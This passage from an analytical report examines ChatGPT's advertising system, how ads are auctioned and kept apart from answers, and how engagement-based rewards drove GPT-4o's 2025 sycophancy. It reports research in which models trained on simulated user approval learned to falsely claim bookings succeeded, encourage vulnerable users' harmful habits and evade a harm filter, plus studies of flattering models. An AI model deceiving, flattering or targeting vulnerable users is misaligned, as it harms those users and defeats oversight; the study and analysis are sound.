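- *Answer independence.* Ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI always labels ads and keeps them separate.
- *Conversation privacy.* OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- *Choice and control.* Users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads, and they will always have some way to avoid ads.
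- *Long-term value.* OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

The test began on 9 February for logged-in adults in the US who used the free plan or Go, which costs $8 a month. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), people who disliked ads could buy a more expensive plan. Those on the free plan could also turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

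At first OpenAI worked directly with a small group of advertisers, who paid according to how many times people saw their ads. In May it opened Ads Manager, a self-service tool, and let advertisers bid for clicks, according to *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). By 31 August it was selling ads at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

That is about $83 million a month, well short of the pace needed to meet OpenAI's goals, which Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) put at $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Even if OpenAI had earned $83 million every month since February, it would have needed nearly six times that in each of the last four months of the year to reach the 2026 goal.

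On 21 October OpenAI said that ads had reached 89 countries and that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that there were 20,000 advertisers in late August. It gave the number of countries as 83, but its own figures of 63 in September and 26 new ones add up to 89.

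By early November OpenAI had also signed deals with two advertising technology firms to fill unused ad space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Advertisers can now set budgets and place bids through the firms' software, but OpenAI still controls which ads appear.

### How OpenAI chooses an ad

OpenAI's *Engineering* page lists a post from 21 October 2026 on how the company built its "ad stack", the chain of software that selects ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the steps in that process, and OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, adds some details. Suppose a user asks for advice on a weekend hike.

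1. *Reading the conversation.* Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If the user has left personalisation on, the system also uses "select signals" from the rest of their activity in ChatGPT. In February OpenAI said these included past chats and past interactions with ads.
2. *Retrieval.* The software searches for ads that resemble the conversation. It considers each ad's text and landing page, and any "context hints" in which the advertiser describes suitable conversations.
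3. *Nomination.* A language model trained for the purpose interprets the chat and proposes candidates.
4. *Filtering.* Other software checks each candidate's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. It also applies targeting and policy rules, keeps campaigns within their budgets and removes duplicates.
5. *Auction.* An auction tool picks the winner and sets the price. The language model has no say in this step.
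6. *Placement.* ChatGPT shows the ad below its answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model. A last check can drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives late, so a slow ad doesn't hold up the answer.
7. *Measurement.* OpenAI records views and clicks. According to OpenAI's *Ads*, a page for software developers, advertisers can also install a "pixel", a piece of code that reports purchases and other actions on their own websites, or send those records from their servers.

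OpenAI says that data on what people do after clicking an ad helps it show more relevant ads. The privacy principle limits what advertisers learn about ChatGPT's users, but it barely addresses what OpenAI learns from advertisers. OpenAI may therefore learn that a person bought boots after clicking an ad.

AI Beat (2026) pointed out in April that OpenAI ran the chatbot, hosted the ads and tracked the clicks and purchases, so only OpenAI could see the whole process. Advertisers have since gained some independent figures. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists more than a dozen outside measurement firms that OpenAI supports. These firms help advertisers work out whether their ads led to sales, but don't help users understand why ChatGPT showed them those ads.

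### A worked auction

OpenAI calls its method a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". It hasn't published the exact formula, so the version below is a common textbook form with made-up numbers:

score = bid × relevance

price per click = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

A hotel chain bids $4 a click to reach the hiker, and its ad has a relevance of 0.5. A boot maker bids $3, and its ad has a relevance of 0.8.

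- Hotel: $4 × 0.5 = 2.0
- Boots: $3 × 0.8 = 2.4

The boot maker wins despite its lower bid. It pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 a click, the lowest bid that would have matched the hotel's score.

The hotel chain could still win by bidding more than $4.80. At $5, its score would be 2.5, and the hiker would see the less relevant ad. Weighting by relevance makes a poorly matched ad more expensive to show without ruling it out, although OpenAI's separate relevance check may remove the worst matches.

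In February OpenAI had described a simpler rule for choosing among several advertisers, under which the ad most relevant to the chat would appear first. Under that rule the boots ad would appear first no matter how much the hotel bid. The help page mentions the auction, but a user who read only the February announcement would misunderstand how money affects the choice.

How the auction works depends on what "relevance" measures. If it is mainly the chance that the user will click, the score is roughly the money OpenAI can expect from showing the ad, and the auction works much like Meta's. If it is how useful the ad is to the user, it restrains revenue. OpenAI says the system aims to maximise value for both advertisers and users. Those aims will sometimes conflict, so OpenAI has to decide how much each one counts, as Facebook's staff had to decide how much a comment was worth, and OpenAI hasn't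 published that weighting either.

There is some evidence that the matching is poor. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported in August that people clicked on the ads at a reasonable rate, but that problems arose after they clicked. Asad Awan, an OpenAI advertising executive, had said that charging by the click puts the risk of poor matching on OpenAI, because an advertiser pays nothing for an ad that people ignore (Digiday's *Maybe ChatGPT is a different kind of a place*). But this doesn't help the advertiser when people click and leave, or the user who had to read past the ad.

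Predicting who will click or buy can also skew who sees an ad, as it did with Facebook's job ads. By August, most ChatGPT ad campaigns bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. OpenAI mentions looking for a job as a reason people come to ChatGPT, but its ads principles don't address skewed delivery.

### The ads principles next to the Model Spec

| | Model Spec | Ads principles |
|---|---|---|
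| Length | 225 testable clauses, by Guo and Wolfe's count | Five principles, about 130 words in all |
| Detail | Many examples of good and bad answers | One to three sentences each, with no examples |
| Testing | A public test suite, with scores for each model | Statements that users' trust has held up, without figures |
| Changes | Dated versions and a changelog | No change to the principles. OpenAI announces new features in blog posts and emails advertisers about changes to the system |

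The difference in testing is especially large. In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low rates of people dismissing ads. In August it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". It didn't define these measures or give any numbers.

Anyone can read the Spec's changelog, but OpenAI promises to email updates about ads to advertisers, at the addresses on their accounts, and not to users. It tells advertisers to expect changes to delivery systems, ad formats and the ways of buying ads.

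OpenAI has announced its larger changes publicly, but it hasn't always explained how they fit its earlier promises. In February it said it would build guardrails against narrow targeting. By August it was offering "custom audiences", which in online advertising usually means lists of people an advertiser already knows. OpenAI may set a minimum size or some other limit for these lists, but it didn't mention one in the August announcement.

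Besides its short principles on ads, OpenAI has ads policies, which among other things list contexts where ads shouldn't appear. Some of its commitments are precise enough that a user could prove a breach with a screenshot. ChatGPT must not show ads on the Plus plan, to users who say they are under 18, or without a label. In January and February OpenAI also ruled out ads near health, mental health and politics.

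This counts against a literal reading of the third prediction, which a precise voluntary rule on ads was supposed to disprove. But these rules all concern what appears on the screen. OpenAI has published the type of auction it uses to select ads and a list of signals, but no rule on how much any signal may count. The prediction seems right about how OpenAI selects ads but wrong about where it puts them.

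Even the placement rules are unclear in some cases. Newsroom America's examples of successful advertisers include WeightWatchers and a wellness brand called Dose. Their ads don't necessarily break the rule on health, which applies to the conversation and not the advertiser, so a WeightWatchers ad could appear under a request for recipes. But many conversations about food are partly about weight, and outsiders don't know which of them OpenAI's software classifies as health conversations.

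The first regular outside checks will serve advertisers. In October OpenAI said it was developing pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS, two companies that assess whether ads appear next to suitable material. This fits Rochefort's description of content moderation as a service to brands. The checks will help a soft-drink company keep its ads away from distressing conversations, but they won't show whether the ads have affected ChatGPT's answers.

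### What outsiders can check about answer independence

In its narrowest sense, answer independence means that the ad below an answer did not change the answer's wording. OpenAI's design supports this. EconoTimes reports that the advertising models and code are separate from the system that generates replies. Stellar Moments, a set of notes on a podcast interview, adds that the answering model "knows nothing about the ad". If so, an advertiser can't pay to have its product recommended in the answer.

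Outsiders can't inspect the code, but they could test OpenAI's claim that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Free users can turn ads off, so researchers could put the same questions to accounts with and without ads and compare how often the answers name brands that advertise. They could also buy ads themselves, as Ali and colleagues did. If ChatGPT began to recommend a little-known brand more often after a month-long campaign, that would be evidence against the claim.

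Neither test would catch an influence that affected everyone. Suppose a user complains of a draughty room. ChatGPT could suggest moving the sofa or compare five electric heaters, and the comparison offers more opportunity for an ad. If training had slightly favoured such answers, accounts with and without ads would receive the same biased advice. OpenAI's "No other objectives" commitment is supposed to prevent this, but checking it would require access to the training process. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly objects that users cannot audit whether answers favour products.

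The ads have also moved closer to the answers. In October OpenAI announced image-based ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating a picture, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* quotes an executive as saying the company wanted ads to be "very native", both in how they are ranked and in how people experience them. OpenAI can also change an ad's headline, resize its images and translate its text, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). None of this breaks the principle as long as the labels are clear, but the more an ad resembles ChatGPT's own writing, the more users depend on the label.

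The most prominent dispute has been about privacy. Zoe Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the ads launched and warned in the New York Times that the company risked following "the same path as Facebook". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*, she argued that OpenAI has to process people's conversations to match ads to them, even if advertisers never see those conversations. This is consistent with the privacy principle, which promises only to keep conversations private from advertisers. Users who assumed that something personal they told ChatGPT would not be used to choose an ad might still feel misled.

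The Next Web also cites an Ipsos survey in which nearly two-thirds of US adults said ads in AI search made them trust the results less. It mentions a boycott campaign that had collected more than 200,000 sign-ups as well. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's report of steady trust, because people often dislike ads but keep using the product, and ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by October. Readers could judge this more easily if OpenAI said whether it measures trust through surveys or usage.

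### Sponsored Agents

In September OpenAI began testing ads that people can click to start a conversation with an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A hiker could ask a boot maker's agent whether the boots are waterproof and how they fit wide feet. Simo had written in January that people might soon be able to ask an ad questions before buying.

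OpenAI is testing sponsored agents in ChatGPT with some US advertisers. OpenAI says it clearly marks the conversation as advertising and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's independent answers and the user's earlier chat, according to a Korean report by 최 (2026), *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*.

Answer independence doesn't protect the user inside a Sponsored Agent, because the advertiser is supposed to influence what the agent says. Suppose the hiker asks whether a rival's boots are better. ChatGPT should compare them fairly, but the sponsor has an obvious reason to have its agent avoid the question. The Model Spec would presumably treat the sponsor like any other business customer, which can restrict the topics but can't make the model deceive people. The ads principles give no guidance on hard cases such as whether a one-sided but accurate sales pitch counts as deception.

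The Next Web (2026) objected to conversational ads in April, before this test began, arguing that a dialogue imitating the interface people came to ChatGPT for could blur the line between commercial and ordinary content more than anything Google or Meta had tried. OpenAI addresses this concern by labeling the ads and keeping the ad dialogue in a separate conversation. Experiments can partly test how well these measures work.

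### Experiments with ads inside answers

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun, Curran and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that embedded personalised product ads in its replies and tested it with 179 people. Participants struggled to spot the ads and preferred the replies that contained hidden ones.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether an AI model can steer people toward sponsored products. About 2,000 people picked an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a conversation with an AI model. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the model actively promoted those books, 61% of people chose one, compared with 22% when a search page displayed them prominently. Most people didn't notice the steering, and a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce its effect.

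The two experiments show how much answer independence matters, and that users would be unlikely to notice, let alone complain, if it failed. They can't show that ChatGPT's current ads manipulate anyone, because in both experiments the chatbot itself did the selling, which OpenAI says ChatGPT doesn't do.

The finding on labels is more worrying for Sponsored Agents, where a model does promote a product and a label is the main safeguard. The situations differ because the hiker has chosen to click on an ad and knows who is selling. Still, testing whether people remember who is selling after ten minutes of friendly advice would be more useful than another assurance that the label is clear.

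### What other AI companies do

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026. *Claude is a space to think* promised not to show ads in Claude or let advertisers influence its answers, and argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to maximise the time people spend in a chat. Anthropic also ran Super Bowl commercials in which chatbots inserted sales pitches into personal advice. Altman called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had already promised not to do that. He had a point about OpenAI's principles, but Anthropic's argument about incentives also applies to ads outside the answers.

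Anthropic's promise is as short as OpenAI's principles, but its main part is much easier to check, because a single sponsored link would break it. The company left open the possibility of changing the policy and said it would explain its reasons if it did.

Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). It already sold ads around the AI-written summaries in its search engine, so the Gemini decision did not affect its main business. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, began testing sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024. By early 2026 it was phasing ads out because it worried that people would stop trusting its answers.

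In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not in the EU or the UK. Someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics to target ads. Because the ad appears in another app, perhaps days later, the user is less likely to connect it with the chat than a ChatGPT user who sees an ad directly under the answer.

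## Engagement pressure in model training

Users' reactions can affect ChatGPT's answers even if ads never do. Whether or not it sells advertising, a developer can shape its model using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or data on how many users return the next day.

### How a reaction becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. A model first learns from examples of ideal answers, written by people or by existing models. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe, fits the Model Spec and is liked by users. OpenAI says the relative weights of these signals shape the finished model's behavior.

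Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his short story is ready to send to a publisher. An honest answer points out that the ending doesn't work, and a flattering one calls the story brilliant. The honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for predicted approval, meaning how much he will probably like it. The flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of *w*, the rewards are:

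- Honest: 0.8 + 0.5*w*
- Flattering: 0.6 + 0.9*w*

The two answers score the same when *w* is 0.5, so the flattering answer wins once approval has more than half the weight of quality. This can happen by accident. If one team adds a signal that gives approval a weight of 0.3, the honest answer still leads, 0.95 to 0.87. If a second team independently adds another 0.3, the flattering answer wins, 1.14 to 1.10, although each change looked safe in its own team's tests.

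User reactions can also affect which version of a model a company releases. Developers often run A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. A company that releases whichever version users like most will tend to release the more flattering one, even if it never used ratings in training. This pressure is probably weaker than the pressure from training on ratings, since the company chooses among a few versions and doesn't adjust every answer, but it recurs with each update.

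### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly complained of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged more serious problems, including that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

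Among other changes, the update altered how the model used memory and recent data and added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had looked beneficial individually but together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The example of the two teams follows the same pattern. OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave the reward signals, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

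Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model before its release, said that it felt slightly off, though some were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

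OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day. The Model Spec had already discouraged sycophancy, but part of the model's training encouraged it, and no release test checked whether the model followed the rule.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testers more influence and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It didn't say how it would measure long-term satisfaction, and didn't promise to stop using ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy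 Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

Later that year, OpenAI added rules on revenue goals and emotional reliance to the Model Spec. These rules apply to the model's behavior and don't limit how much a thumbs-up can count in training.

### Usage targets inside OpenAI

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. They learned that by April 2025 OpenAI was treating daily and weekly return rates as an important measure of success. The company had narrowed the update to a handful of candidates. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's own account had said only that such tests measure "usage patterns", along with ratings and side-by-side preferences.

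The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that a version called HH was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. After the complaints, OpenAI went back to a version from March, although Sam Altman said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. It kept the March version because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

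OpenAI told the Times that it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong said it pays attention to whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Return visits are a reasonable sign of usefulness when someone uses ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets, but a less convincing one when someone relies on it for company, because a return visit looks the same in the data whether ChatGPT is helping that person or isolating them.

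OpenAI had evidence of this problem from a study with MIT that included a month-long trial with 981 people. Participants who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab stressed that this was a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more. Even so, frequent use is poor evidence that a product is good for its users.

OpenAI's own account confirms the main facts about the release, and Turley spoke on the record about how the company came to track usage. These sources matter because the Times has sued OpenAI over its news content (Faisal, 2026, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*), so readers might suspect the newspaper of hostility.

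OpenAI's priorities may have changed again. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* described a report that the company wanted staff to focus on short-term revenue instead of user growth. This wouldn't necessarily reduce the pressure to keep people chatting, because a company that sells ads can earn more when each user has more conversations.

Court cases could reveal more. State attorneys general asked OpenAI for documents in June (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*), and on 14 October eight states sued the company, mainly for allegedly claiming that harmful products were safe. The states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling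 Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users, which addresses the safety claim more than the engagement claim. The complaints are allegations, and a model's flattery doesn't prove that its developer wanted it. Documents on how OpenAI chose its reward signals would be much better evidence.

### Training a model on simulated users

Researchers can test what happens when a model learns only from approval, though they can't rerun OpenAI's training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes one such test. It started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. Other AI models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. Harmful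 behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In one scenario, simulated users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use and rated the model well if it encouraged them, so it learned to do that.

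Most real people would not reward that kind of encouragement, so in the second scenario the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users reward it. They gave those users background details suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A check of 50 randomly chosen users' conversations would include, on average, one user from the targeted group.

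The fixes they tried worked only partly:

- *Adding safety training.* This made little difference even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did make the model look better on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
- *Filtering out harmful conversations.* A second AI model removed conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

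Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, including when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

These results show that training on approval can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often this happens in commercial chatbots. The study had no real users, and the researchers acknowledge that one of their scenarios was unrealistic. Approval was also the model's main or only reward, whereas OpenAI used it alongside several others. But harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the problem wasn't limited to one small model.

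### What flattery does to the people who rate it

Simulated users can't show whether real people reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

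They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical version of GPT-4o. Those who used the sycophantic version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Participants also rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The short-story example therefore looks optimistic, because it assumed that the developer could measure quality separately from approval. If the developer measures quality by asking users, flattery raises that score as well, and giving quality more weight doesn't solve the problem.

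The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers told the critical model to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference could come from people disliking a harsh chatbot. A comparison with a neutral one might have found a smaller gap. The researchers also asked participants whether they would use the model again but didn't track whether they did.

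The study used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Withdrawing that update therefore couldn't have ended sycophancy, and models from other companies also tended to be sycophantic.

The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the results are weak evidence about 2026 models. A leaked OpenAI document is more recent but less precise. Faisal, summarising a November 2026 report in the Times, writes that users sought life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, and that nearly half of those conversations concerned relationships or other problems between people. OpenAI's model behaviour team had warned that ChatGPT could inflame users' emotions, start analysing before it had enough context, and give definite answers to questions such as "Will he love me again?" As Faisal describes it, the document has no figures for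 how often this happened. OpenAI told the Times that it was working with mental-health experts on a test of how new versions handle such questions.

In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's public test suite for the Model Spec uses short conversations, so it would probably miss these patterns too.

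### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about training

The fourth prediction was that optimisation targets would change without notice. The April 2025 update fits it closely. OpenAI added a reward signal but didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It later admitted that its release notes had said too little. Users learned of the signal only after they had noticed its effects.

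OpenAI explained the change about a week after the release, while Facebook's changes to the weight of emoji reactions stayed mostly hidden until documents leaked years later. OpenAI also promised to announce future updates, and its release notes have since described some changes in behaviour, such as the cut in clickbait-style endings in March 2026. The notes don't cover which signals OpenAI added or dropped, so outsiders can't tell whether the reward has changed again, or test the prediction beyond the one important case where it was right.

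OpenAI could keep its commitment not to optimise for time spent and still push hard for engagement. Someone who opens ChatGPT for one minute every day adds almost nothing to total time but counts as a daily user every day. The October 2025 target of 5% more daily users was therefore compatible with the commitment, as was the choice of a model partly because people came back to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time, but this doesn't show whether they are better off.

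| Question | What is public | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does ChatGPT flatter people? | The Model Spec discourages it | Yes, by giving it disputes in which most people think the user is wrong |
| Does it treat vulnerable people differently? | The Spec has rules on emotional reliance | Partly, with test accounts that imitate vulnerable users over many weeks |
| Do ratings count in training? | OpenAI said in 2025 that they had | No |
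| How much do they count? | OpenAI has given no weights | No |
| Do return visits affect which version OpenAI releases? | Employees say they did in April 2025 | No |

Anthropic's constitution discourages compulsive use of Claude, but it doesn't give the weight of any reward signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries credit Anthropic with building a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI added one to its release checks. Anthropic's promise to keep ads out of Claude removes one reason to maximise use, but another remains, because subscribers who stop using a chatbot will probably stop paying for it. ChatGPT had no ads in April 2025, so advertising can't explain ChatGPT's sycophantic update that month.

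### How training differs from ranking a feed

Facebook's feed score and OpenAI's reward both combine signals using weights the company chooses. In both cases, people's immediate reactions were easy to collect, and the results included things users would not have asked for. Williams and colleagues note that recommender systems already learn by repeatedly collecting reactions and retraining, and they expect similar commercial incentives to shape language models.

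A feed ranks posts that other people wrote, using new predictions for each reader. Training changes the model itself, so a poor choice of weights can affect how it words its answers to everyone at once. This difference is shrinking as chatbots use memory to adapt to each person. The simulated experiment also showed that one model can learn to treat a few users very differently from the rest.

Mistakes in training are also harder to correct individually than mistakes in a ranking formula. Facebook could cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero without changing the other weights. OpenAI couldn't remove only the flattery from GPT-4o, so it went back to an older version, which Altman still considered too sycophantic.

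Bad training can be easier to notice than a bad ranking formula. Facebook users couldn't see that a comment counted as much as 30 likes, but ChatGPT users could post screenshots of the model praising an idea for a soggy cereal cafe, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Users can catch the problem this way when a model flatters nearly everyone. If it harmed only one user in fifty, most people would see nothing wrong, and the few affected might be the least likely to complain.

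## Where the comparison with AI specifications fails

When angry political posts filled Facebook's feed, the company could answer that politicians had written them. OpenAI couldn't give that answer about ChatGPT's praise for the soggy cereal cafe, because its own model wrote it. Chatbots also differ from social media in who pays for them, how their rules take effect, what outsiders can test and which laws apply. Some of these differences undermine the five predictions about AI developers, and others support them.

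### Whose words the rules cover

Meta's Community Standards limit what other people say on Meta's platforms, while a model specification limits what an AI company's own product says. If Meta removes the clip the man posted of his colleague, it removes his speech, whereas a ChatGPT user who gets a refusal loses only an answer, unless they wanted the model to write something for them to publish.

In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the US free-speech group FIRE argued that a model transmits its developer's expression, because the developer makes expressive choices when training and fine-tuning it. On that view, OpenAI's Model Spec resembles a newspaper's editorial guidelines more than Meta's rules for users. Readers can complain to a newspaper, but few would expect an outside panel to order it to rewrite its opinions.

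This strengthens the prediction that developers write detailed rules for visible outputs first, since they have to answer for those outputs. It also helps explain why neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has set up an equivalent of the Oversight Board. Zuckerberg justified the Board by saying that private companies shouldn't make so many decisions about speech on their own. That argument is less persuasive when a company is deciding what its own product says. The platform record therefore gives less reason to expect outside review of chatbots than it first seemed to.

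### Rules that help build the product

Social media moderators apply content rules to posts that already exist, whereas AI developers use their specifications in training, so the text affects a model's answers before anyone asks a question. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compared social media and generative AI feature by feature and found that chatbot moderation mostly happens before the user sees anything, often without the user noticing. Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* quotes the legal scholar Joan Barata as saying that some of a chatbot's content policies are "implemented at the technical level" rather than written as rules.

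A specification can therefore have more effect than a content rule, because one sentence used in training may change millions of answers without anyone citing it. The public can also learn something about training from a specification, whereas the Community Standards did not describe how Facebook scored posts. This weakens the prediction that published rules would cover only what users can see.

The use of specifications in training does little to weaken the prediction that optimisation targets change without notice, because a specification is only one influence on training. At OpenAI, compliance with the Model Spec is one of several reward signals, and readers can't tell how much it counts. In April 2025 the Spec discouraged flattery while another signal rewarded it. OpenAI could change how its models behave by changing the weights of these signals, without changing the Spec.

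### One model and a separate ad system

*Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a Forum AI essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, describes a social media platform as four layers: the inventory of posts, the ranking, the recommendations and the advertising. Safety staff set different standards for each layer. They intervened more when the platform pushed a post to strangers than when it showed the post to users who had chosen to follow the person who wrote it. The essay argues that these layers collapse into "a single unified blob" in a chatbot, because one model supplies the material, orders it and suggests what to ask next.

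This is only partly true. If it were entirely true, a rule for the model's answers would also be a rule for ranking, and the asymmetry could hardly arise. But when a user complains about a draughty room, the model chooses which to mention first, moving the sofa or buying a heater, and that choice is a kind of ranking. The Model Spec's rule against pursuing revenue applies to it, whereas nothing in the Community Standards determined which of two permitted posts Facebook should show first.

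But advertising, which the author counts among the layers that merge, has stayed separate in ChatGPT. Separate software finds the ads and an auction picks the winner, while the answering model plays no part. OpenAI has to keep it that way to honour its commitment to answer independence, because a model that also chose the ads could let them affect its advice. Keeping that commitment therefore keeps advertising in a separate system that the Model Spec doesn't cover. The prediction that revenue systems get short principles is unaffected for ads but looks weaker for the part of ranking that now happens inside the model.

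### Promises about revenue and time

Facebook's content rules did not cover how the company should make money, but the specifications of OpenAI and Anthropic both address their developers' revenue. OpenAI has also made a commitment about time spent in ChatGPT. Both companies published these commitments without a leak or a court order, which weakens the predictions that revenue systems would be covered only by short principles and that most of the rest would come out through leaks and law.

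Zuckerberg talked publicly about time spent on Facebook in 2018, but in an announcement that the company never had to update. OpenAI put its rule on revenue in a document with a changelog, so outsiders would notice if it deleted the rule.

Outsiders would have more trouble noticing if OpenAI kept the rule but worked around it. The rule limits the model's goals, not the company's, so it didn't prevent the 2025 target for daily users. Neither company has published a number or limit that outsiders could use to judge whether its training respects these commitments, so the commitments are less precise than the rule that would have disproved the prediction.

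### Who pays

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. In 2024, Appel noted that one way AI companies differed from social media companies was that they mostly offered a free version and charged for a better one. OpenAI has since begun selling ads, but its ad business is still small compared with Meta's.

In August 2026, ChatGPT's ads were earning $1 billion a year. About 10.4 million subscribers to its $8-a-month Go plan, less than 1% of its weekly users, would bring in as much. Meta's revenue in 2024 was around $160 billion, based on its internal estimate that $16 billion was about 10% of the total. But OpenAI reportedly aims to earn $100 billion from ads in 2030, which would take more than a billion Go subscribers to match.

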